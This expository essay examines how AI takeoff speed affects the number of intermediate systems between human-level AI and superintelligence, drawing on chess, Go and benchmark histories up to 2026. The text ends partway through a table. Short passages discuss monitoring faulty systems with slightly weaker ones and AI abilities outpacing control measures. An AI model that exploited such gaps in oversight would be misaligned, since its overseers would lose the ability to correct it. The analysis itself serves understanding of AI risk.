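# How AI takeoff speed affects the number of intermediate intelligences between humans and superintelligence

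## Takeoff speed and how intermediate intelligences are counted

AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. Writers on the subject disagree about what would exist along the way and about how long the transition would take, with possibilities ranging from minutes to centuries. An intermediate intelligence is an AI system or an enhanced person more capable than today's humans and less capable than the most advanced system under consideration. Whether a faster takeoff leaves fewer intermediate intelligences depends on what one counts and on how the size of each improvement changes when progress speeds up.

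### Where the passage begins and ends

In the best-known version of the question, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) how long it will be, once a human-level machine exists, until some machine is radically superintelligent. Both the start and the end of that interval are open to interpretation.

"Human-level AI" loosely means AI that does cognitive work about as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, collects several stricter definitions. One that is common in expert surveys requires a system to be no worse than an ordinary person at most occupations. A much more demanding one, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, requires a system to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical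 AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Google DeepMind plan around a level between the two, a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The choice of starting point changes the count independently of takeoff speed. An author who starts at the typical worker has a longer period to cover than one who starts at the best experts. Systems between those two levels are intermediates for the first author but come before takeoff for the second, even if both expect the same history.

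The upper end of the range also depends on the definition used. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work, but Bostrom also defines a higher level, "strong superintelligence", far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* lists the points on his illustrative curve in order: human level; a "crossover", after which the AI itself supplies most of the inputs to its further improvement; the level at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation; and strong superintelligence.

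### Bostrom's three speeds and the later use of "slow"

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, because different speeds allow different responses. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. According to *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, he considers a slow takeoff reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate and work out how to give AI the right aims.

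Later authors set different boundaries between fast and slow takeoff. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months and a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Sarma and colleagues present this test alongside Bostrom's definition. Such a takeoff could be over in a few years, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale and much faster than what he calls slow.

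A three-year takeoff is moderate for Bostrom, soft in the LessWrong wiki and slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compiles such definitions, and was written after people repeatedly gave unexpected answers when asked what they meant by "slow" and "fast". The LessWrong wiki draws the most convenient boundary, with hard takeoffs lasting minutes to months and soft takeoffs lasting years to decades.

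### Speed and continuity

"Slow" has also come to mean "smooth", and this confusion causes more error in counting intermediates than the first. The forum writer Raemon objects to this usage in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. AI contributes to AI research throughout a smooth takeoff but contributes little until near the end of a sharp one, so Raemon weakly expects the smooth version to finish sooner by the calendar.

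A takeoff is continuous if there are no large jumps between one system and the next, however fast it happens. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, a type of neural network that produces images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made nearly photorealistic ones. Progress was fast, but no project leapt far ahead of the rest. Each paper added small improvements and more computing power to the one before, and there were many intermediate networks.

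Shah and colleagues assume that general AI ability rises without large jumps relative to the inputs that produce it, such as computing power and research effort, but they don't assume that it rises smoothly over time. If AI systems take over AI research, research effort could increase so quickly that ability might appear to jump when graphed against time, even if it rises smoothly when graphed against effort.

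Their evidence for small steps is fairly good. They searched for tasks on which a model went from chance performance to above 90 per cent in a single scaling-up and found only a few. In the two they describe, the newer model used roughly ten or more times as much training computation as its predecessor. They also point out that smooth growth can look abrupt when a handful of models spans a huge range of computation, so part of an apparent jump comes from how rarely models are built. But the evidence covers models up to early 2025, most of them well short of expert level at most tasks, so it can only suggest how the steps beyond human level will go.

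The opposite combination, a long takeoff with a large jump, is also possible if AI improves little for years and then leaps ahead. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, separates two questions: whether AI that improves AI will produce explosive growth, and whether there will be a sudden jump around human level even without that feedback. On its reading, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answers yes to both, the economist Robin Hanson answers no to both, and Christiano expects explosive growth without the jump. Yudkowsky and Christiano can therefore agree that the late part of a takeoff would be extremely fast and still disagree about how much comes before it.

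### Four things to count

"The number of intermediates" can refer to levels of ability, such as Bostrom's crossover and his civilisation-sized system. A continuous takeoff passes through every level between its start and end, however fast it is, so this count depends only on how finely one divides the scale. It is the least informative of the four counts because no system has to stay at a given level for more than an instant.

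One can instead count distinct systems, meaning the separate models that somebody trains and runs. This number is always finite. Ord (2026) stresses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI improves in discrete steps, because every way of building a better system, from making new chips to doing new training runs, takes some time to complete.

A third way to count intermediate intelligences is by how many systems or people exist at the same time. A stage might consist of one machine in one laboratory, a dozen rival models, or many thousands of enhanced people. Takeoff speed does not determine this number. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* allows for an explosion in which all projects accelerate together and none pulls ahead. A large jump differs because one project will presumably make it first.

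The final count includes only stages that last long enough to matter. Stage duration is how long one intermediate intelligence remains the most capable in existence, and it can be very short even when there are many systems. Sarma and colleagues record that four companies released leading models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each model briefly topped the benchmarks. Grok 4.1 from xAI came first, followed by Gemini 3 from Google, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic and finally GPT-5.2 from OpenAI. Going by the release dates, the first three led for one day, six days and seventeen days. This was not a takeoff, but it shows how much the counts can differ. Four distinct systems were available by the end, but none of the first three had led for as long as three weeks.

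How long a stage needs to last depends on what people need to do during it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defends dealing with faulty AI systems as they appear, arguing that each will be only slightly more capable than the systems available to monitor it. That works if repairs take less time than the stage lasts, but continuous progress does not guarantee that they will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that if AI's abilities grow faster than the means of controlling them, the gap widens even without a sudden jump, though it need not become large or dangerous.

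### The arithmetic of steps

Simple arithmetic shows how speed enters each count. The numbers here are invented and are not forecasts. Let *G* be the gap in ability between the first human-level system and superintelligence, *v* the speed at which the best available ability rises, and *s* the step in ability from each leading system to its successor. For now, all three are constant. The transition from the first human-level system to superintelligence then takes time *G/v* and consists of *G/s* steps. The last step produces superintelligence itself, so there are *G/s* − 1 intermediate systems. Each is the leading system for time *s/v*.

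If the step size between intelligences is fixed, takeoff speed changes how long each stage lasts but not the number of intermediates. For example, a 24-point gap between humans and superintelligence, divided into 4-point steps, has six steps and therefore five intermediates. At 2 points a month, crossing the gap takes a year and each intermediate leads for two months. At a tenth of that speed, it takes ten years and each of the five leads for twenty months.

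Now suppose that a new system appears every *T* months, because training and testing take that long however fast ability is rising. Each step then covers *vT* points, and the number of steps is *G/(vT)*, so a faster takeoff has fewer intermediates. With a new system every four months, the fast passage has three steps and two intermediates, while the slow one has 30 steps and 29 intermediates.

| What stays fixed | Speed (points a month) | Step (points) | Length of passage | Intermediates | Each leads for |
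|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 4 points | 2 | 4 | 12 months | 5 | 2 months |
| Step of 4 points | 0.2 | 4 | 120 months | 5 | 20 months |
| New system every 4 months | 2 | 8 | 12 months | 2 | 4 months |
| New system every 4 months | 0.2 | 0.8 | 120 months | 29 | 4 months |

Suppose also that a developer needs three months to test a system and correct its faults. With the fixed step, all five intermediates last that long in the slow passage, but none do in the fast one. With the fixed schedule, every intermediate lasts long enough at either speed, but the fast passage gives the developer only two chances to learn, and each new system is 8 points beyond the last, compared with 0.8 in the slow passage.

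If a single step takes AI from human level to superintelligence, there are no intermediates at any takeoff speed, whether that step comes after ten minutes or ten years. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes two ways this might happen. The first system to reach human level might overshoot it by a wide margin, or there might be enough spare hardware for the system to scale up at once. The paper also gives whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain on a computer, as an example of progress arriving all at once, because a project 99 per cent complete would presumably have far less than 99 per cent of the ability.

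Takeoff speed is the size of the step from one system to the next divided by the time between them, so a tenfold rise in speed means larger steps, shorter intervals or some of each. The number of intermediates depends on how much the steps grow. If the interval alone shrank tenfold, from four months to about twelve days, the fast takeoff would have 29 intermediates, the same as the slow one.

Ord gives the best reason to think that the interval cannot keep shrinking. His "generation time", the time taken by one cycle of AI helping to build better AI, corresponds closely to *T*. It ranges from decades for a new generation of chip-making machinery, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for a change to the software around a model. Ord thinks the fastest cycles would soon run out of improvements to make on their own, and that overall generation time will reach a minimum. After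 that, any further acceleration has to come from larger steps. One danger he sees in AI-driven research is that larger jumps per release would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. On this view, a moderately fast takeoff might keep most of its intermediate intelligences, but an extremely fast one would start to skip them.

A constant speed is unrealistic. Ord retells a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of doubling computer speed and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and so on. Ten doublings would pass through nine intermediates in just under four years. The first would lead for a year and the ninth for about a day and a half, and only the first four would last longer than a month. Ord sees great practical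 obstacles to such a takeoff, but the model illustrates how acceleration makes the stages nearest to superintelligence the shortest.

### Why a single scale is a simplification

All this arithmetic places every intelligence on one line, and Ord gives two reasons to doubt that such a line exists. The first is that there is no agreed way to weigh different abilities against one another, and a system may be ahead on some and behind on others, as current models are. Organisations show the same problem. A contributor to *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of the forms superintelligence might take, remarks that the retailer Target is probably much smarter than any individual at arranging its defences against theft, though it may have taken months or years to do so. Whether a company ranks above or below a person therefore depends on how much one values speed.

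The second difficulty is that ranking systems from weakest to strongest does not show how far apart they are, even if everyone agrees on the order. Chess players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. Six successive gains of 400 points are equal on the Elo scale, but the sixth raises the odds by more than the first five combined. Ord gives a more extreme example. As a machine's reliability approaches 100 per cent, its average time between failures goes to infinity, so the same improvement is a short finite distance on one measure and an infinite one on the other.

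Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the systems, so it doesn't affect how many distinct systems there were or how many months each was the most capable. It does change *G*, *v* and *s*, and so affects any claim that a particular step was large. Two people could agree on every system and date in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was continuous.

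## Chess, draughts and Go programs passing through human skill

Some writers expect AI to pass from weak to strong human ability almost at once, because they think the human range is tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky draws a longer line, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two close together. Both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks minor genetic differences may account for the gap between them. A chimpanzee's brain differs from theirs far more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be much farther to the right.

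The essay measures distance between brain designs, not time. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the idea with dates. If AI reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Nobody could train and release a second system in a day, so at most one system would fall within the human range.

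Games offer a way to check this, because players had ranked human skill long before programs came near the top.

### How long the crossings took

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, compared the argument with the historical record. For each task, it set a beginner level and a top human level, then looked for the first program to reach each level. *The range of human intelligence* reports the early results, and a series of studies from 2020 gives more careful dates.

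*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television. Nobody knows exactly how well it played, but by 1962 it had beaten a man who later became Connecticut state champion. The crossing ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness. Chinook never beat him, so 38 years is the time it took to reach near-parity with the best human. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can force a draw from the starting position, which leaves little room for further progress.

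Programs took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a real-time war game. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner-level programs to the game's release in 1998, based on what people who write such programs say. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. AlphaStar was then at a high professional level but not clearly superhuman, and the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. By October 2019 it could defeat 99.8 per cent of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019).

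The exception is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The player gets five guesses at what each picture shows. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts set the untrained human level at 19 per cent error, the median of five people it tested. The trained level was 5.1 per cent, the error of an annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures. The program AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with 15.3 per cent error, and another, ResNet, passed the trained level in 2015 with 4.5 per cent.

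The table adds chess, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and Go, from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top level | Top level used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | above the highest human rating |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | best human player |
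| Draughts | under 10 years | about 38 years | near-parity with the champion |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 20 years | high professional |
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years | one trained annotator |

If the human range were very narrow, programs should have spent a long time below it and a short time inside it. Only ImageNet fits this pattern, and its upper human benchmark is low, since nobody sorts these pictures for a living and a true champion might do much better. The games are skewed towards a wide range because human beginners play chess about as badly as anyone can, so the first complete program already matched them.

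### Chess: many leaders and small steps

A chess beginner has an Elo rating of about 800, an average player about 1500 and a professional about 2200. The highest human rating is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The table shows some of the chess programs built as machines passed through this range.

| Program | Year | Rating | Average gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
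| Bernstein's program | 1957 | about 800 | |
| Novag Super Constellation | 1984 | 1631 | 31 |
| Rybka 1.2 | 2006 | 2902 | 58 |
| Leader of the Swedish list | 2020 | 3558 | 47 |
| Stockfish | 2024 | 3586 | 7 |

The 1957 figure is shaky because it comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The later figures come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the first entry on the association's list, and Adrien (2024) gives the latest.

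The table omits IBM's Deep Blue, which examined more than 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in 1997 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). AI Impacts leaves it out because winning one short match does not prove a higher rating, and instead dates the end of the crossing to when Rybka passed Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. Another AI Impacts page, *Historic trends in chess AI*, does treat Deep Blue as the point where programs became superhuman. Using 1997 shortens the crossing to 40 years, which still does not support the idea of a one-day passage.

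The Swedish list has one leader at the end of each year, so as many as 22 programs may have held first place between 1984 and 2005, all of them below the best human. At a gain of 58 points a year, each year's leader would be expected to score only about 58 per cent against the previous year's leader. The biggest jump, in 2008, equalled four years of normal progress. Deep Rybka 3 replaced an older Rybka just as the testers moved to faster computers, and AI Impacts thinks both contributed.

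Chess programs kept improving at about the same pace after they passed the best human, with the average from 2006 to 2020 slightly slower than before. They took more than a decade to go from matching the best players to far surpassing them, though the introductory site AISafety.info describes that change, in both chess and Go, as taking "just years". The programs rated between Rybka and today's Stockfish are fully intermediate intelligences, though only at chess, and this stage has lasted about as long as programs took to get from the level of an average player to Kasparov's.

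A reader of Alexander's post suggests that progress was so steady because of how older programs searched. They examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth. The number of sequences multiplies with each extra move, so exponential growth in computer speed increased the depth by only a roughly constant amount each year.

### Go: a long stall and a short sprint

Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades to professional 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Grace finds that programs had passed beginner level by 1987, but evidence of their early strength is poor because they rarely entered human tournaments. They were certainly weak for a long time. In 1994 the computer world champion lost three games to young players despite a 15-stone handicap.

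Go programs improved faster after 2006, when the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position partly by playing many random games from it to the end. Programs using it had reached low dan grades by 2009. Zen reached 5 dan on an online server in 2011, and Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, reached 5 dan in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. The best programs therefore gained about one grade in the three years after 2011.

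DeepMind's AlphaGo then added neural networks trained on expert games and on games against itself. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. The ratings below are from DeepMind and use a separate scale from the chess ratings. The last column counts from each version's first known games.

| Version | First known games | Rating | Time until the next version |
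|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3144 | 5 months |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3739 | 9 months |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 | 4858 | 10 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5185 | |

The first three versions of AlphaGo each led for between 5 and 10 months, less time than a chess program that held first place for a full year. Go differed from chess far more in the size of the steps between leaders. The Lee version was rated 595 Elo points above the Fan version, which implies an expected score of about 97 per cent against it. Go is therefore closer to the case in which new systems arrive on a fixed schedule and faster progress means fewer of them, whereas chess had small steps and many leaders.

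Writers disagree about what this rapid progress proves. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes Yudkowsky's view that AlphaGo contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI and still "broke trends on Go performance". He argues that a graph of playing strength would not look gradual, even if a list of AlphaGo's technical predecessors did.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the policy researcher Miles Brundage plays down the surprise of AlphaGo's success. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, against one or two on Facebook's rival program, and used far more computing power than any earlier Go program. Other Go programs were also improving before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. An experimental version of Zen that used neural networks briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, and Facebook's program had gained two or three grades in a few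 months. In 2011, one forecaster extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was off by about a year.

Brundage's account explains much of the jump, but not all of it. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee, Zen needed three handicap stones to beat another top professional. The best program outside DeepMind was still well short of the best humans when AlphaGo had already surpassed one of them. But AlphaGo did not skip the professional range entirely. Fan Hui won two of five informal games against the first version, and Lee won one game against the second.

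When DeepMind ran the same AlphaGo software on different machines, its rating rose from 2181 on the smallest to 3168 on the largest, which Brundage describes as the difference between amateur and professional skill. He takes this as a hint that human skill spans a fairly small range. He suggests that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same methods on better computers might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. If so, the number of intermediate systems would depend on how much spare computing power exists when somebody finds the right method.

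AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after three days of training. It must have gone through every level of human play in those days, but only as successive states of one program. People needed the preceding decades to find the method and build the computers.

### Choosing where the human range begins

The time programs took to cross the human range depends heavily on which human marks the bottom of it. Grace ends the Go range in 2017. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year, and the October version then won 89 of 100 games against the May version. She reasons that if the May version could win even slightly more than 11 per cent of games against Ke, the October version should win more than half.

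Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to beating Ke Jie in 2017, but only six from strong amateur level, if Zen's 5 dan in 2011 marks the start. The win over Ke came 19 months after the first win over a professional. Chess programs took 49 years from beginner level, but 22 counting from the Novag machine of 1984, which was a little better than an average player.

The later starting points are fairer to Yudkowsky because he was comparing brains, and a chess beginner differs from a champion mostly in years of practice. A person of ordinary talent who trained as hard as the champion would still lose but would be rated far above 800. Strong amateurs are a rough stand-in for such people, though many are also talented. Even from strong amateur level, programs took years to reach champion level, and Go programs barely improved for about half of that time.

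### Why similar brains might perform so differently

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and had used Go to support it. Katja Grace's data changed his mind about the record, and in his post he tries several ways to reconcile the argument with the data.

One explanation, Grace's own, is that harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation and natural selection removes them only slowly, so people will differ in ability however hard it is to design a better brain. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part seldom improves it. AI Impacts gives the example of runners, whose bodies share nearly the same design although the best run a mile about four times as fast as the mediocre. This weakens the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. Alexander objects that the explanation leaves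 the gap between a mouse and an average person looking just as huge as before.

He next considers whether brains are poorly suited to chess. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it will be very slow. Perhaps most people play chess in a similarly indirect way, and gifted players use more of the brain's real power. His counterexample is driving, which uses the vision and coordination that brains evolved for. Even so, self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to him stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

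Programs may also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and so land in the human range on average. After Deep Blue's win, people still knew strategies that troubled computers, and teams of humans and computers could beat either alone. Alexander finds it odd that the average falls in the human range so often. One of his readers offers a good explanation, that people only stage contests when both sides have a real chance of winning.

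The last possibility is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong and the human range is enormous. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Alexander looks for support in brain size, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, a spread about as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. He rightly calls this a very weak proxy, since size explains little about how well a brain works. If the human range is this wide, AI improving at a constant rate would take a long time to cross it. But evolution would also have covered a vast distance quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

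### Whether games predict general ability

AI Impacts warns that most of its cases are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training affects it less. If so, the long time that game programs took to go from beginner to champion level overstates how long general AI would need to cross the human range. The group also notes that AI might cross this range much faster if it improves itself. A stronger general system might help people write the next one, which stronger chess programs did not do.

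The rapid progress in Go may be a poor guide for the opposite reason. It came when a large company took over a problem that small teams had been working on. Companies already spend enormous sums on general AI, which leaves less room for a similar jump in effort.

Game players can also be ranked on a single scale by who beats whom. General ability has no agreed ranking, a difficulty that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also raises, so there may be no single date when a general system enters or leaves the human range.

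In 2025 Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He added that this time was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or roughly five years, and that AI had arguably reached the lower level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. Five years is much longer than Alexander's single day, but shorter than any of the board-game crossings measured from beginner level.

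## General AI models measured against people, 2022 to 2026

Researchers compare general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, using benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) rather than league rankings. But the best models become too good for most benchmarks to measure within one to three years. *Interpreting ECI* describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another group has put people on a closely related scale, which lets researchers estimate when models passed different kinds of people and count the models in between.

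### How the index works

Epoch AI builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability *C* equals a test's difficulty *D* should score 50 per cent. As capability rises above that point, the score climbs towards 100 per cent, faster when *a* is larger. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

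OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 at its medium setting. It scored 78 per cent on a set of school mathematics competition problems and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, whose problems are closer to research.

Epoch AI notes that an ECI score is informative only when compared with other models' scores. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this because the spacing of the scores depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. As with the Elo scale, this objection casts doubt only on claims about the size of a gain.

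### Where people fall on the scale

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treats groups of people as if they were AI models. The Lab collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into tiers and fitted them together with the AI scores. The capabilities below are in the original paper's units, not ECI points.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | When the best models reach it |
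|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | people with doctorates or professional expertise in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | the best individual results | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The 95 per cent interval for the last date runs from May 2027 to March 2028. AI models would take four years and ten months to go from the level of the average human to that of the top performer. Yudkowsky allowed a similar period in 2025, roughly five years, although he started counting in 2024.

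These dates apply only to technical and scientific tasks. Of the 38 benchmarks, the Lab removed eight that are easy for people and hard for models, such as visual puzzles and common-sense questions. When those eight were included, average humans ranked above domain experts. Crowd workers had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts the hard science tests, so a single scale could not place both groups correctly.

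The forecast for top performers is weakly supported because only two scores define that tier. One is a top player's result on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The other is the 90 per cent that a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got on a set of hard problems. The 95 per cent interval does not include the uncertainty about where the tier belongs.

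The Lab also got its dates from a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each time, so the dates can't be used to detect acceleration. The first two gaps between tiers are almost equal, and the line crosses them in 14 and 15 months. The last gap is twice as large and takes 29 months.

Progress since then may have been faster than the line. In the Lab's data, teams of exceptional mathematics students and experts together solved 35 per cent of a FrontierMath test in four and a half hours. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd noted that models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September. The two figures may not cover the same questions.

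One reader objected that models cannot have passed average humans, since average humans still have jobs. The Lab replied that human experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the models, but it agreed that the tests leave out ambiguity, social context and long projects. Reaching a tier therefore requires much less than reaching human level under any of the definitions in RAND's survey, which concern whole occupations.

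### Ahead on some abilities and behind on others

In August 2026 the same group replaced its single score with four, one for each kind of ability it could separate in the data.

| Ability | Typical tests | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | chemistry, biology, FrontierMath | above every human tier | |
| Agentic capabilities | long tasks, such as software projects | level with skilled generalists | committees of experts by mid-2027 |
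| Fluid intelligence | abstract puzzles | level with skilled generalists | experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | general knowledge and reading | nobody had tested recent models | |

AI models outscore experts on science tests partly because they remember more. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43 per cent and the best model 81 per cent, because the questions covered far more of chemistry than any one chemist knows.

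The other rows are less certain. Only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, so the group had to add assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of its ten runs placed people differently, with the best models still worse than the average human at abstract puzzles but about to pass every human tier on long tasks.

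METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar divide when it tested models on work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when they designed new tests for AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

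Many models have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to an ordinary person. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI, and human experts still outperform the best models on them.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best model answered 95 per cent correctly, compared with 81 per cent for experts in the relevant field. Highly educated people from other fields answered 22 per cent correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

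Whether such models lie between human and superhuman depends on which ability is used to judge them. No model has yet risen above human level in its weakest ability, so by that standard there have been no intermediate AI systems so far. If models are judged by their strongest ability, every leading model since 2023 counts, because all of them beat the human groups on the science tests. Judging by the weakest ability fits the usual meaning of superintelligence, but judging by the strongest is more useful for assessing a particular danger, since a model that is superhuman only at finding software flaws can still do harm that no person could.

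Uneven progress also lengthens the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. If the four-part forecast is right, models passed the best people in science by August 2026 and will pass them at abstract puzzles in mid-2028. Every leading model between those dates would be better than the best people at science but not at abstract puzzles, however fast each ability was improving.

### The leading models between generalist and expert

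The single score is still the only measure with a long record of dated results, so it is the best one for counting intermediate models. The Lab puts skilled generalists just below Claude 3 Opus and domain experts level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives ECI scores and release dates for both models and all those between them. The table lists each model that had the highest score when it was released.

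| Model | Company | Release | ECI | Days in the lead | Step to the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.57 | 40 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 127.25 | 34 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 128.33 | 11 | 3.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 24 May 2024 | 132.32 | 111 | 4.11 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 136.43 | 96 | 5.85 |
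| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.28 | 113 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 9 April 2025 | 144.03 | | |

Six models led during the 405 days between the two tiers, for an average of 67.5 days each. The average step was 2.9 points. Only three of the six led for at least three months, the time the hypothetical developer in the opening section needed to test a system and correct its faults.

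Counting all distinct systems gives a much larger number. More than 50 models on Epoch's list score between Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, including many released when better ones already existed. Most were smaller, cheaper or free to download.

The list of leaders is less certain than scores with decimal places suggest. Epoch's interval for GPT-4o runs from about 118 to 131 and its interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 125 to 134, so the order of neighbouring models could easily be wrong. The list also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Of the four models that RAND says held the lead in turn in late 2025, only Gemini 3 Pro set a record on the ECI.

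### More leaders, smaller steps and shorter stages

Epoch finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The comparison of steps below uses the same list of scores. Its first period starts with Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia model that Epoch dates to January 2022, and its last ends with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Period | Steps | Average step | Average stage | Speed |
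|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to February 2024 | 3 | 5.5 points | 254 days | 8 points a year |
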